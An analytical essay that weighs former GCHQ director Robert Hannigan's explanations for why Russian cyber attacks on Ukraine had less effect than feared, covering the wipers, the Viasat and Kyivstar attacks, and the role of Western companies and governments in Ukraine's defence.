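# Robert Hannigan on the cyber war in Ukraine and its lessons

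## What was expected of Russian cyber attacks in 2022, and what happened

Robert Hannigan, who ran GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from 2014 to 2017, has discussed the cyber war in Ukraine in a few articles and interviews since 2022. Before Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, many commentators predicted that a devastating cyber attack would accompany it. A cyber attack here means an operation that disrupts, damages or destroys computer systems or data, not one that only spies on them. *Wadham Head on Cyber Crime, Spying and AI* (Whitebloom, 2023), an interview with Hannigan for Oxford University, says many had predicted "a digital 9/11". No such event occurred. Russia attacked Ukrainian networks heavily, especially in the first days, but most of the organisations it hit reportedly suffered limited disruption. By summer 2022, Russia had also not begun the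 cyber campaign against Western economies that some governments feared.

### The predictions

Some forecasters expected cyber attacks to open the war, and a few thought they might decide it. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, wrote in January 2022 that "the opening salvo is likely to be with offensive cyber capabilities". A month earlier, William Courtney and Peter Wilson of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had warned of cyber attacks large enough to create "shock and awe" and break Ukraine's defences or its will to fight. The journalist Maggie Miller suggested that Russia might take down the power grid. Some even thought Russia need not invade, because it could get much the same result with cyber strikes from its own side of the border. The cyber conflict researchers Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk collected these forecasts to argue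 against them in *There Is No Cyber ‘Shock and Awe’*, published by War on the Rocks.

Western governments worried about their own networks as well as Ukraine's. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) says that CISA, the American cyber security agency, feared that malicious software would spread quickly around the world during the war, as it had before. In late January 2022 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Hannigan had founded, told big businesses to strengthen their defences, the South China Morning Post reported.

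These fears rested on what Russia had already done to Ukraine:

- On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 230,000 people in western Ukraine, according to the National Security Archive's *A Chronology of the Cyber Aspects of the War in Ukraine* (2023). The outage lasted about six hours.
- On 17 December 2016 a second attack, on a single transmission substation, caused an outage of 75 minutes. The software was reportedly the first found in use that could cause a blackout by acting directly on grid equipment.
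- On 27 June 2017 malware known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to some 65 countries, including Russia itself, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. It cost Ukraine about half a percentage point of its gross domestic product.

In early 2022 it was reasonable to suppose from that list that a country willing to do this in a limited conflict would do much more in a full-scale one. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk publicly drew the opposite lesson from it two weeks before the invasion, as Maschmeyer later recalled in Lawfare. In both blackouts, the grid's operators switched to manual control and restored power within hours. Security specialists call this resilience, the ability to contain an attack and restore service quickly, as distinct from preventing it. NotPetya did real economic damage, but its makers lost control of it and it hurt Russian companies too.

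The two researchers had also tested thousands of cyber and military operations from 2014 to 2016, the most intense period of the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine, and found no significant correlation between the two in either direction. They saw little reason to expect a different result in 2022, when the same hacking groups, with the same skills, would be attacking the same sorts of target. They predicted that military force would remain Russia's main instrument. The cyber danger they took most seriously was that an attack on Ukraine would accidentally spread to other countries.

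### January to April 2022

The first visible attack of the year was crude. On 14 January hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites, about 70 over the course of the campaign. The Week's *Is the UK at risk of Russian cyberattacks over Ukraine support?* quoted the message on the foreign ministry's site, which told Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect worse". Administrators restored most of the sites quickly, and no data was lost.

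In the same month, investigators found WhisperGate on government systems. It was a wiper, malicious software that erases data so that infected computers stop working, and its makers had disguised it as ransomware. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, writing within weeks, said it was discovered before it could do any damage. Jeremy Fleming, then head of GCHQ, wrote in The Economist in August 2022 that Russian military intelligence was responsible for WhisperGate, and he counted it among the first attacks of the invasion.

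Denial-of-service attacks came next. These flood a website or network with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. On 15 February they disrupted the sites of Ukraine's defence ministry and two of its largest banks, and another wave followed on 23 February.

That second wave coincided with a more destructive attack on 23 February, the day before the invasion. According to Microsoft's *The world's first hybrid war*, attackers used malware against hundreds of Ukrainian systems in government, information technology, media, energy and finance. Security companies named the main wiper HermeticWiper. They found another, IsaacWiper, on 24 February, and a third, CaddyWiper, in mid-March.

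Hannigan described this phase a few months later in *The Complex Reality of Cyber War and Ukraine*, an article for The Cipher Brief, an American national security website. He compared it to an artillery barrage fired to soften up the country before the ground war. He also said that much of the wiper malware suggested the attackers had got into the networks well in advance. This is usually called pre-positioned access, a hidden foothold that an attacker gains early and keeps for later use. If he is right, it counts against one part of Maschmeyer and Kostyuk's case, their reading of the January intrusions as short-term and opportunistic.

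The best-known attack of the war came within about an hour of the first Russian troops crossing the border. On 24 February Russian military intelligence disabled modems on the satellite network of Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military and government as well as civilians. The American government later assessed that Russia had meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. It said in a statement quoted by 19FortyFive that the attack had also disabled tens of thousands of terminals outside Ukraine. In Germany the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity. This spillover was close to the accident that Maschmeyer and Kostyuk had warned about, though far smaller than NotPetya.

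The Viasat attack's effect on the Ukrainian military is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, and most people took him to mean military communications. A Ukrainian spokeswoman then said there was no information that the attack had worsened communications within the military, and Zhora later agreed with her. Bateman (2022) compares these statements in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* and calls a military effect plausible but unconfirmed. He also notes that experts disagree about the attack's importance. Dmitri Alperovitch thought it was perhaps the most strategically important cyber operation ever carried out in wartime, while James Lewis thought it ultimately gave Russia no military advantage.

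Hannigan wrote that once the fighting started, Ukrainian civilian hackers answered their government's call to attack Russia, which he considered "genuinely new and unpredictable". Russia has long relied on criminal gangs as proxies (groups that attack on a state's behalf or with its tolerance), but some of the gangs now split along national lines.

In April, Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit behind the 2016 attack, tried to cause a third blackout. It targeted a Ukrainian energy company with a new version of its 2016 grid malware, set to cut the power on 8 April. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, working with the Slovak security company ESET, reported that it had stopped the attack in time.

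By then the pace had already dropped. Bateman, Beecroft and Wilde (2022), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that Russia's first attacks, which hit dozens of networks, were perhaps the largest series of destructive cyber attacks ever, but that Russia kept up the pace for only a few weeks. Bateman adds that the later attacks were also weaker and less inventive, though still far more frequent than before the war. This fits what Hannigan told Whitebloom, that cyber attacks are most effective in the run-up to a conflict. Once the fighting had begun, physical weapons such as missiles and artillery did far more damage to the same kinds of target.

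Academics and officials disagreed about whether Russia's cyber campaign had failed. Good Authority's *Putin’s invasion of Ukraine didn’t rely on cyberwarfare. Here’s why* concluded on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks into the invasion, that the expected campaign had never emerged. But in April 2022 two serving NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, called cyber operations Russia's biggest military success of the war up to that point. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) found people describing the same events both as the "world's first full-scale cyberwar" and as having "fallen flat".

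Bateman attributes the disagreement to people using different standards. Sceptics asked whether hackers had paralysed Ukraine, which is a very high bar. Their opponents looked for signs that hackers and troops were coordinating, and gave Russia credit for these even when the coordination achieved little. The evidence also comes largely from interested parties. Ukraine's government had reason to sound upbeat, technology companies have a commercial reason to present their help as essential, and a hacked company such as Viasat may prefer to play down the damage.

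Hannigan took a middle view in 2022, writing that there had been "no shortage" of Russian cyber activity and that its effects were hard to quantify. The record supports that view, so the question is why so many attacks achieved so little.

### Hannigan's position and his statements

As director of GCHQ, Hannigan set up the National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, the public body that advises British organisations on defending their networks. He also shared responsibility with military colleagues for Britain's national offensive cyber programme, according to *Robert Hannigan CMG*, his profile at RUSI, the London defence institute where he is a fellow. Few people who comment in public on Russian cyber attacks have been in charge of planning offensive cyber operations.

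However, he left the agency five years before the invasion and speaks about this war as an informed outsider. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, he said the serving heads of the FBI and MI5 were "much more current than I am". He was talking about terrorism, but the same caution applies to what he says about Ukraine.

He also has a commercial interest. BlueVoyant (2018), which sells cyber security services, announced in May 2018 that it had appointed him executive chairman of its European business. He had already chaired its European advisory board since the company's launch. In 2026 his RUSI profile gave his title as European Chairman, while his own website listed him as chairman of BlueVoyant International from 2017 to the present. James Rosenthal chairs the company's main board, according to SecurityBrief US.

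His other main post is Warden, or head, of Wadham College, Oxford, where he studied Classics. The university announced his nomination in *Robert Hannigan nominated as next Warden of Wadham College* (2021), and the college still listed him as Warden in June 2026.

Hannigan, who credits private companies with a large part of Ukraine's defence, works for BlueVoyant, a private company that sells cyber defence. He has the most direct stake in his advice on supply chains. His 2022 article ended by urging Western economies to prepare for attacks that arrive through their suppliers, and he returned to the point in 2025. BlueVoyant monitors clients' suppliers and planned to expand that service in 2026. The advice may well be sound, since NotPetya reached its first victims through a Ukrainian company's accounting software.

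His account of the war has to be pieced together from four statements:

- **Summer 2022:** his article for The Cipher Brief, on why the cyber conflict had not spread to the West.
- **Autumn 2022:** the interview with the Combating Terrorism Center for its journal, *CTC Sentinel*, mostly about terrorism, with remarks on the limits of destructive cyber attacks and on commercial satellite imagery of Ukraine.
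- **19 June 2023:** the Oxford interview by Whitebloom, on why the predicted strike did not come.
- **Autumn 2025:** an interview from a conference in Riyadh, The Cipher Brief's *Former GCHQ Chief*, in which he credits a "coalition of defense" with keeping Ukraine running.

Details in the other three pieces give their approximate dates. The article advertises a conference on Wednesday 17 August, which fits 2022. The *CTC Sentinel* interview mentions the killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri "this summer", and Hannigan spoke in Riyadh about the recent attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

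All four sources date from after the invasion. Whitebloom reports that Hannigan "was not expecting a massive cyber-strike", but the words are hers, published almost sixteen months after the invasion began without one. He may well have thought so at the time. But *Britain must be prepared to fight cyber-wars against Russian 'mayhem'* (Merrick 2017) reported in July 2017 that he was warning ministers about Russian behaviour in cyberspace, and when he discussed the invasion on Exponential View's podcast *How the Russia-Ukraine Conflict Will Change Cyberwar* (2022), on 9 March 2022, the absence of a large attack was already the topic. In his 2022 article, he defended the official warnings and said it remained likely that Russia would at some stage use its hidden footholds against Western targets. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk deserve the credit for the forecast because they published their doubts before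 the invasion.

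## Why the attacks had less effect than feared

Hannigan gives half a dozen reasons across his 2022 article in The Cipher Brief and his 2023 interview in the University of Oxford's *From Wadham to GCHQ and back*, and he does not rank them. Some concern restraint, where Russia chose not to do damage it could have done, and others concern Russia's ability. The distinction matters because Russia dropped most other forms of restraint as the war went on, so the reasons based on restraint should have stopped applying.

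### Hannigan's reasons

The first is timing, since a state gets most from cyber attacks before a war, when it wants political effect without open fighting.

His best-known reason is that Russia wanted Ukraine's networks to keep working, because destroying the systems of a country you plan to run "poses a dilemma". He wrote that Russia expected to install a puppet government in Kyiv within days and assumed it would need those networks to communicate and exert control.

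Russia also underestimated Ukraine's cyber defences, just as it underestimated the army, and did not foresee how many civilian hackers would answer Kyiv's call for volunteers. The point about defences is well supported, but the volunteers probably mattered much less. Bateman gives them little weight because their "IT Army" soon did nothing but attack Russian targets. Those attacks could protect Ukraine only by distracting Russia's own hackers, and he found little sign that they did.

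Hannigan also attributes the limited effect to the split among Russia's criminal proxies. Russian criminals contributed less than many analysts expected. According to Bateman, much of their activity against Ukraine was low-level denial-of-service attacks, while the big gangs mostly attacked targets elsewhere. Hannigan does not show that the split caused this, and some criminals may have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see.

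In the Oxford interview, Hannigan also mentions that cyber attacks can rebound on the attacker. NotPetya is a precedent, and Bateman found no report of similar self-spreading malware after the invasion began. That would fit a Russian decision to be careful, although Russia was not careful in the Viasat attack, where most of the disruption fell outside Ukraine.

Finally, Hannigan thinks states overestimate their own cyber capabilities, as they do their armies. State cyber threats "can't do everything", he said. This explains why forecasts were wrong as much as why the attacks had less effect, but it suggests that capacity was limited, an explanation better supported by evidence than most of the others listed here.

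### The wipers that spared part of the network

To support the point about working networks, Hannigan writes that some of the wipers were "carefully selective" and preserved the attackers' access to the organisation by not deleting "key domain information". He does not name them, but the description fits CaddyWiper, which ESET (2022) first detected on 14 March 2022 on several dozen systems in a small number of organisations.

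The "domain" here is a group of Windows computers that are managed together. A server called a domain controller holds the user accounts and permissions, and an administrator can use it to push settings or software to every machine in the group. An intruder who controls that server can do the same.

In *CaddyWiper*, IBM analysts Del and Dwyer analyzed a sample of the program. It first checks the computer's role in Windows. If the computer is a primary domain controller, the program stops and does no damage. Otherwise, it overwrites the users' files, moves on to drives D through Z, and then overwrites the start of each physical disk, where the partition information is stored.

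At least one other wiper also exempts domain controllers. Cisco Talos found that DoubleZero, which appeared by 17 March, stops running if it is on one. HermeticWiper, from the eve of the invasion, is a weaker case. Netskope compared two nearly identical samples and found that the newer one skips some of its steps if it finds a folder that is present on every domain controller.

Hannigan takes the selectivity as a sign that Russia wanted to inherit the networks. The simpler reading is that the attackers were protecting their own access. ESET saw attackers distributing CaddyWiper from a domain controller, so wiping that server would have destroyed the machine they were attacking from. Splunk, a software company that also analysed the code, concluded that the attackers wanted to be able to strike again without breaking in a second time.

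The simpler explanation, that the attackers wanted to keep their access, is the better one. CaddyWiper left an organisation with its list of user accounts but without its files or usable computers, which would have been of little use to an occupying government. The dates also count against Hannigan's explanation. If plans for occupation had shaped the malware, the most selective wipers should have appeared in the first days, but the two clearest examples date from mid-March, when the plan for a quick victory had already failed. Hannigan's phrase "maintaining access to the organisation" fits an intruder's aims at least as well as an occupier's.

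A later wiper, SwiftSlicer, did not spare this data. Tenable reports that the attackers spread it through the domain's own management system, and that it then overwrote the folder holding the directory data. The code does not show why. Russia may have given up on inheriting anything, or these attackers may no longer have needed that foothold.

### What the wish for working networks can explain

This explanation does not depend on the wipers, and Giles (2023) also accepts it for the opening phase of the war. In *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, he writes that Russia held back from further destructive attacks on communications and other infrastructure because it assumed Ukraine would fall without a fight.

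Kherson shows how Russia might have used the networks of a country it had captured intact. Within weeks of taking the city, the occupiers ordered officials to reroute its internet and mobile traffic through Russia, where they could monitor and censor it. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, notes in *Cyber War and Ukraine* that some Russian units also relied on Ukraine's commercial phone networks, so they damaged their own communications when they destroyed those networks.

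Bateman disagrees. He thinks Russia's wish to preserve networks for military use and infrastructure for an occupation mattered little. He points out that Russia attacked Ukrainian telecoms companies from the first day and that its missiles hit data centres and broadcast towers. His best argument is that Russia's cyber attacks peaked around the invasion and then fell. If Russia had been holding back in the hope of a quick victory, they should have become more frequent and severe once that hope was gone. He allows one possible exception, attacks on industrial equipment such as the power grid's, which did not come until April.

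Russia's wish to keep Ukraine's infrastructure working for its own use may explain why hackers did not attack the power grid on 24 February. By 8 April they were trying to, in an operation that Victor Zhora, the Ukrainian cyber official, said would have cut off power to 1.5 to 2 million people. From October Russia was bombing the grid on a large scale, and on 4 November President Zelensky said that 4.5 million people had lost power. A wish to preserve the infrastructure therefore does not explain why cyber attacks were limited that winter. Hannigan never said it did, since his argument is about what Russia believed at the start.

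### Missiles compared with cyber attacks

Zhora said in a talk described in RUSI's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front* that destructive cyber attacks are much less relevant in a brutal physical war. Russia can hit a power station with a missile and does not need a complicated hack. Lewis adds that a commander can see when a missile has wrecked a radar, but a hacked radar may look the same from outside as a working one, and the damage from the hack may not last.

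Bateman's study is the most thorough attempt to test this. He separated attacks that disrupt or destroy systems from operations that collect intelligence, and mostly left out website defacements and denial-of-service attacks. He then grouped the attacks by type of target and compared their actual effects, rather than the effects Russia intended, with those of physical weapons on similar targets. The figures, all for 2022, come from Ukraine's government, Microsoft and other outside sources.

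| Target | Effect of cyber attacks | Effect of physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms providers, to 1 May | 5 disruptions | 21 disruptions, some of them due to wartime money problems |
| Electricity, to early November | No known outages, 2 failed attempts | Repeated blackouts affecting up to millions of people |
| Military equipment, to June | No publicly known cases | About 400 tanks and 700 artillery systems lost, according to Kyiv |
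| All targets, to late June | About 50 organisations hit, with limited effect on their work | 3,654 missile strikes |

Bateman concluded that physical weapons did several orders of magnitude more damage than cyber attacks to almost every type of target. He concedes that a missile strike and a data deletion are not equivalent units, and few of the hacked organisations have said publicly what happened to them. The gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates contained large errors.

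Hannigan also saw little military benefit from Russian cyber spying. Russian gunners found their targets mainly with drones, and he knew of no evidence that hacked location data had guided their fire.

The comparison explains why cyber attacks mattered so little to the course of the war, but not why so many of them failed. Russia kept trying to do by hacking what it was already doing with explosives. In July 2022 the energy company DTEK reported an unsuccessful cyber attack while Russian forces were shelling one of its power stations. The hackers presumably would have caused a blackout that month if they could have.

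### Prepared for a short war

American officials put more weight on Russia's poor performance. Mieke Eoyang, then the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, said in November 2022 that Russia's cyber forces had "underperformed" and had not prepared for such a long conflict. According to The Record's *Russia's cyber personnel has 'underperformed' in Ukraine*, she thought Russia had made its attacks less intense and less sophisticated partly to rebuild its arsenal and partly to avoid drawing in NATO.

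The arsenal needs rebuilding because an attack usually uses up the malware and access it depends on. Once a wiper has run, security companies can recognise it, and the victim looks for how it got in. Giles cites Google's finding that the attacks around the invasion wasted access that Russia had spent months acquiring.

The pace of the attacks fits this. Microsoft counted 22 organisations hit by destructive attacks in the first week, then about three attacks a week for five weeks, and only one a week from mid-April to late June. It found almost none in August and September. New malware also declined, with four new types in the first week and none between early April and late June.

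Bateman doubts that poor planning was the main problem. He argues that hackers surprised by the invasion should have got better as they adapted, whereas Russia's hackers got worse. This is a good objection to the idea that nobody had warned the hackers, but it does not answer Eoyang's version, in which they prepared thoroughly for a few days of war and used up most of what they had. Bateman gives high importance to two closely related factors, the small size of Russia's cyber forces and their slowness to replace what they used.

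Hannigan and Eoyang both note that Russia expected a short war. Hannigan argues that this gave Russia a reason to hold back, while Eoyang argues that it left Russia with little in reserve. Eoyang's explanation fits the steep fall in attacks after the first weeks much better, because Russia had every reason to escalate by then.

Hannigan wrote in 2022 that Russia's capacity was "not limitless" and expected it to concentrate its skills on the invasion. Russia only partly did so. Microsoft counted more than a third of the Russian activity it saw against known targets between late February and June as directed outside Ukraine.

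Zhora says Russia was also constrained because it had lost some important footholds in Ukrainian networks before the invasion, technology workers were emigrating, and sanctions made cloud computing harder to obtain. Losing the footholds would have hurt immediately, since replacing them takes time. The effects of emigration and sanctions are much harder to measure.

### Attacks that nobody saw

Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, argued in March 2022 that people were looking for the wrong thing. He said that significant cyber attacks had taken place, but that they were more covert and insidious than the catastrophe people had expected (Patja, Pell and Rid, 2022, *Thomas Rid on Ukraine and Cyberwar*).

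Much of the later evidence supports him. Ukraine's cyber agency counted 242 operations to gather information in the first four months and 56 that disabled systems, though it could not clearly classify another 498. Shortly before the invasion, hackers broke into the interior ministry and took a national car insurance database. Russian troops then arrived in captured towns with lists of the names, addresses and phone numbers of people to arrest. The lists may have drawn on many sources besides hacking, but Giles writes that Russia's use of captured personal data had lethal consequences.

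But spying is not an attack in the sense used here, and Rid's point is weaker for sabotage. Ukraine has reasons to hide successful attacks on its army, but Bateman argues that it had the same reasons to hide the effects of Russian radio jamming, which researchers documented in detail anyway. A large number of damaging hacks would probably have become known too.

A small number of successful attacks might have gone unnoticed at the time. Bateman's study, published in December 2022, records no power cut caused by hacking during the war. A later article, *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, lists a sabotage of the grid in September 2022 among the few cyber operations with serious consequences. One missed case does not overturn his comparison with missiles, but it is a reason to be cautious where he reports no successful attacks.

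### How well the defence held

Lewis thinks Russia had limited success mainly because Ukraine's defences were better than expected. Ukraine had been learning from Russian attacks since 2014. It prepared the likely targets, watched important networks continuously and reacted fast, with help from foreign governments and companies. Lewis considers fast reaction most important because any network can be breached.

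The power grid is his best evidence, because the Russian unit behind the earlier blackouts failed to cause another in April 2022.

A good defence also involves keeping essential services running during an attack and recovering quickly. When Ukrtelecom, the country's largest fixed-line operator, was attacked in March 2022, its connectivity fell by 85 percent, partly because the company cut off most customers to keep capacity for the army and essential services. It had largely restored service by the next day.

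Strong defences explain why each attack achieved little, but Eoyang's explanation better accounts for the fall in the number of attacks. Strong defences would explain that fall if Russia was giving up in frustration, but its repeated attempts on the grid suggest it was not.

### Kyivstar, December 2023

On 12 December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million mobile subscribers. Phones and internet connections failed across the country, and some air-raid warning systems stopped working. The company restored services in stages, finishing on 20 December. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, said the intruders had been in the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers.

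The attack on the phone company is the hardest case for almost everyone's explanation of why the attacks had limited effect. Russia was clearly no longer holding back to preserve the network for an occupation, and the defenders neither kept the attackers out nor noticed them in time. A year earlier, Bateman had written that Russian cyber attacks had produced no visible cascading effects and that Ukraine's internet had no obvious choke points. He may have been right about the internet, but a single phone company with 24 million customers was a choke point of another kind.

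A preference for missiles does not explain the attack either. Physical strikes had disrupted Ukrainian telecoms many times, but this time hackers took a national operator offline without one. The attack supports Rid's argument, because the intruders went unseen for months. It also supports the arguments about capacity, because it took at least seven months of access to prepare, if Vitiuk was right, and Russia did not follow it with a series of others on the same scale.

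Hannigan told the Combating Terrorism Center in 2022 that cyber attacks can disrupt people's lives but that it is "quite difficult" to do destructive damage that is "really long lasting". He was answering a question about terrorism but speaking about cyber attacks in general. The Kyivstar attack supports his point about duration, because it wiped much of the company's computing equipment but kept the service down for only about a week. Ukrtelecom had recovered in about a day. The longest known outage was Viasat's, where some modems were still offline after more than two weeks and the company had to ship tens of thousands of replacements.

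Hannigan's remark holds for services, provided that the victim has backups and people who can rebuild the system. Even then, eight days without phones could matter a great deal at the start of an invasion. The remark does not cover lost data, and Microsoft found that Russian attackers had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of Ukrainian systems. The Record's *Another data wiper found in Ukrainian critical infrastructure* describes a later wiper, PathWiper, that overwrites files with random data so that nobody can recover them.

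### The first weeks and the later war

Hannigan's account fits the first weeks best. Russia had prepared its attacks in advance and used most of them at once, and it probably spared some infrastructure for a short time because it expected a quick victory. Even then, strong defences limited the damage more than Russian restraint did, since Russia was already attacking dozens of organisations and the army's communications.

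Hannigan's argument that Russia wanted to keep networks working for a puppet government in Kyiv explains very little from about April 2022. By then Russia had used up much of its stock of access and malware and was slow to replace it, missiles did more damage to the same targets, and Ukraine usually repaired what the hackers broke. Large attacks were rare but remained possible where intruders could stay hidden for months. Hannigan's less quoted remarks, that capacity has limits and that lasting destruction is difficult, describe this period better.

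## How much companies and allied governments contributed

By 2025 Hannigan was giving most of the credit to the defence. He told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had withstood an "avalanche of attacks" through a "coalition of defense" with technology companies, large and small, and allied countries, particularly the United States and those in Europe. He also praised Ukraine for drawing on its own skilled citizens, whatever their backgrounds. Ukraine used the cloud, renting storage and computing power in companies' data centres, which he said had "saved them essentially by putting stuff outside the country".

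In the same interview, Hannigan said that government cannot defend everybody, though people still expect it to. It can advise and regulate, but companies have to protect themselves. He had told the Combating Terrorism Center in 2022 that commercial satellite imagery of Ukraine was in many cases better than the military equivalent. He wanted governments to make better use of such private data but saw no need for a "huge new bureaucracy" to study it.

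Ukraine received a great deal of help, but it is hard to say how much of its success came from that help rather than from its own work since 2014 or from Russian mistakes.

### Moving government data abroad

Before 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of foreign companies' clouds. The state's registers sat on servers inside the country, where a missile or wiper malware could destroy them. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament allowed public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to move their systems abroad, according to *Russia's War in Ukraine* (Black, 2023), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Brooks, in *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine*, dates the change after the invasion, perhaps because the government extended the permission under martial law.

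Amazon moved critical government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft moved the data of government agencies and state-owned companies free of charge. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, values all of Microsoft's technical support at more than half a billion dollars. Brooks reports that within days of the transfer, Russian fire destroyed one of the main servers in Ukraine that held government data. In the first year of the war, Ukrainian officials said that "not a single registry has stopped operating" because of Russian cyber attacks.

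Hannigan's case is strongest on moving Ukraine's data to the cloud abroad, because Russian missiles could reach anywhere in Ukraine that the data might be stored. But Black warns other countries against relying on a last-minute move, which often needs special equipment and physical access to the old servers. Organisations also carry old software flaws into the cloud, and once the data is out of missile range, hacking is the only way left to attack it. Some things cannot be moved abroad, including much of the equipment of a mobile operator such as Kyivstar.

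Companies also had to protect the servers left behind, because Russian troops might capture them. In Kherson the occupiers seized data centres and network equipment. In *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Beecroft (2022) notes that Cloudflare, an American internet company, moved its encryption keys elsewhere and set up its local servers to become unusable if anyone disconnected them.

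### Warnings and protection from denial-of-service attacks

Large security companies have software on millions of computers around the world. If they find new malware on one computer, they can quickly update the rest to block it. When Microsoft found WhisperGate in January 2022, it warned the White House, which put the company in touch with the Ukrainians. Microsoft also set up a 24-hour encrypted channel to the Ukrainian government.

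Black counts at least two cases in which this kind of cooperation disrupted a Russian attack. One was the April 2022 attempt on the power grid, and the other was a destructive malware attack on a shipping company in Lviv. These cases are good evidence because someone found a specific piece of malware and acted on it before it could do its full damage.

Governments shared information too. Major General William Hartman, who led the American military's Cyber National Mission Force, said that his side and the Ukrainians had exchanged more than 6,000 "indicators of compromise", technical traces that reveal an intruder (The Record's *Q&A with Gen. Hartman*). But Bakalynskyi and McDonough (2025) write in *Learning the lessons from Ukraine’s fight against Russian cyber warfare* that Western governments have often hesitated to share sensitive information with Ukraine, or even with each other.

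Denial-of-service attacks need a different remedy, because the flood of traffic is usually too big for the victim's own connection. A company with a very large network can take in the traffic, filter out the hostile part and pass on the rest. Google announced that it would help protect more than 150 Ukrainian websites from such attacks, and Asia Times called the help from Google and Cloudflare crucial to keeping much of Ukraine's infrastructure online. Asia Times's claim is plausible, since these attacks were very common. But they rarely do lasting damage, so stopping them does not explain why Russia's more destructive attacks achieved so little.

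### The American team that arrived before the invasion

US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, had been sending teams to Ukraine since 2018. A team puts sensors on a network with the host's permission, learns what normal activity looks like and investigates anything unusual. It then advises the network's owners, who remove any intruder themselves.

The fourth team arrived in early December 2021 for a short planning visit. With some 130,000 Russian soldiers massing on the border, its leader, a Marine Corps major, decided the plan no longer fit and asked for the rest of her team immediately. They stayed for about 70 days and watched three important networks.

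None of those three networks suffered a wiper attack in January 2022. Hartman was right not to claim credit for this, because three is a very small sample and nobody outside Russia knows whether the attackers had meant to hit them. Black cites a more telling report that the mission led to the removal of destructive malware from Ukrainian Railways' networks before the war. The trains then carried civilians away from the fighting. If the report is accurate, removing the malware may be the most valuable thing that outside help achieved.

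### Donated services

Many companies wanted to help but did not know whom to ask in Kyiv. Greg Rattray and other American security executives set up the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a non-profit group, to put them in touch with Ukrainian officials. The officials told the group what they needed, and it found companies to provide it. The help included threat analysis, advice and searches for systems exposed to the internet.

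A representative of CDAC said in May 2024 that it had arranged $20–30 million of help (Schroeder, in *Building the digital front line*, a 2025 report for the Atlantic Council). Rattray later put the total at more than $30 million (Kauffman, in *Ukraine's cyber defense shows why resilience may matter more than prevention*). These figures measure what companies gave, not what the help achieved. Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that they struggled to find out whether their help had worked. Some of it was wasted because Ukrainian offices sent the same request to several companies, hoping one would answer.

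Rattray's favourite example is the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar. He had expected the company to be down for weeks and said it was back online in two days. He can only have meant the first services to return, since Kyivstar took eight days to restore them all. The recovery was still fast, but it mostly shows how well a Ukrainian company could rebuild its own network.

The British Foreign Office, by contrast, pays security companies to work for Ukrainian agencies, which decide what the companies do. The National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice. Industry experts told Schroeder that the arrangement worked very well. It is a good model for the kind of partnership Hannigan recommends, but here the government is paying companies as well as advising and regulating. Beecroft argues that companies will join a large defensive effort only if governments bring them together and give the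 effort legitimacy, and that they will eventually want compensation.

### Outside help and Ukraine's own preparation

Beecroft gives outside help the most weight. He concludes that it greatly increased Ukraine's capability and let the country respond to attacks on a much larger scale than it could have alone. He also thinks years of training would not have been enough without rapid reinforcement, because Ukraine entered the war with known weaknesses, above all its dependence on servers inside the country. However, eight of the ten people he interviewed worked for companies that were providing help. The other two were a British official and a Ukrainian. Beecroft is open about this, and he calls the strength of the defence only one of several factors.

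Black, who worked from public evidence up to November 2022, gives Ukraine the "lion's share of credit". He cites its years of experience and practical steps such as sending response teams from Kyiv to regional offices on the day of the invasion. His best argument is that shared intelligence helps only people who can act on it. Without trained staff and a good view of their own networks, the Ukrainians could not have used most of what they received. But he also says no country has the resources to withstand such a long campaign alone, and he concedes that much of what Ukraine did remains secret.

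Axon, Saunders and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from the donors' side in *Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity*. In May and June 2023, the Oxford researchers held interviews and two group discussions with 12 experts from companies, governments and think tanks. The experts thought Ukraine's existing skills and companies' long-standing contacts there had let the help take effect quickly. They also described donated tools that nobody used or that did not fit Ukrainian systems. None of the 12 was Ukrainian, which the researchers acknowledge as a clear limitation.

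Between August and October 2025, CCDCOE surveyed 39 people in 21 Ukrainian organisations, and an overwhelming majority said that international partnerships had significantly improved their defences. The respondents saw the results at first hand, but they also had a reason to want the help to continue.

None of these studies can separate the two causes properly, because none compares organisations that received help with similar ones that did not. The causes also overlap, since some of Ukraine's preparation was foreign aid, including a $37 million American project that began in 2020. Other improvements were mainly Ukraine's own work. Ukrainian officials estimated that pirated or unsupported software, which often misses security fixes, fell from more than 80 percent of the software on the country's networks in 2014 to 20 percent in 2020. Activists and officials achieved much of this by reforming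 how the state buys software.

Black's view is more convincing for the defence as a whole, and even the Americans Brooks interviewed agreed that Ukrainians had done the vast majority of the work on their own systems. Outside help mattered most when it provided things for which Ukraine had no good substitute, such as data centres beyond the reach of missiles and information on new malware from around the world. Hannigan is right about the partnership, but his short 2025 account leaves out the eight years of preparation that made it work.

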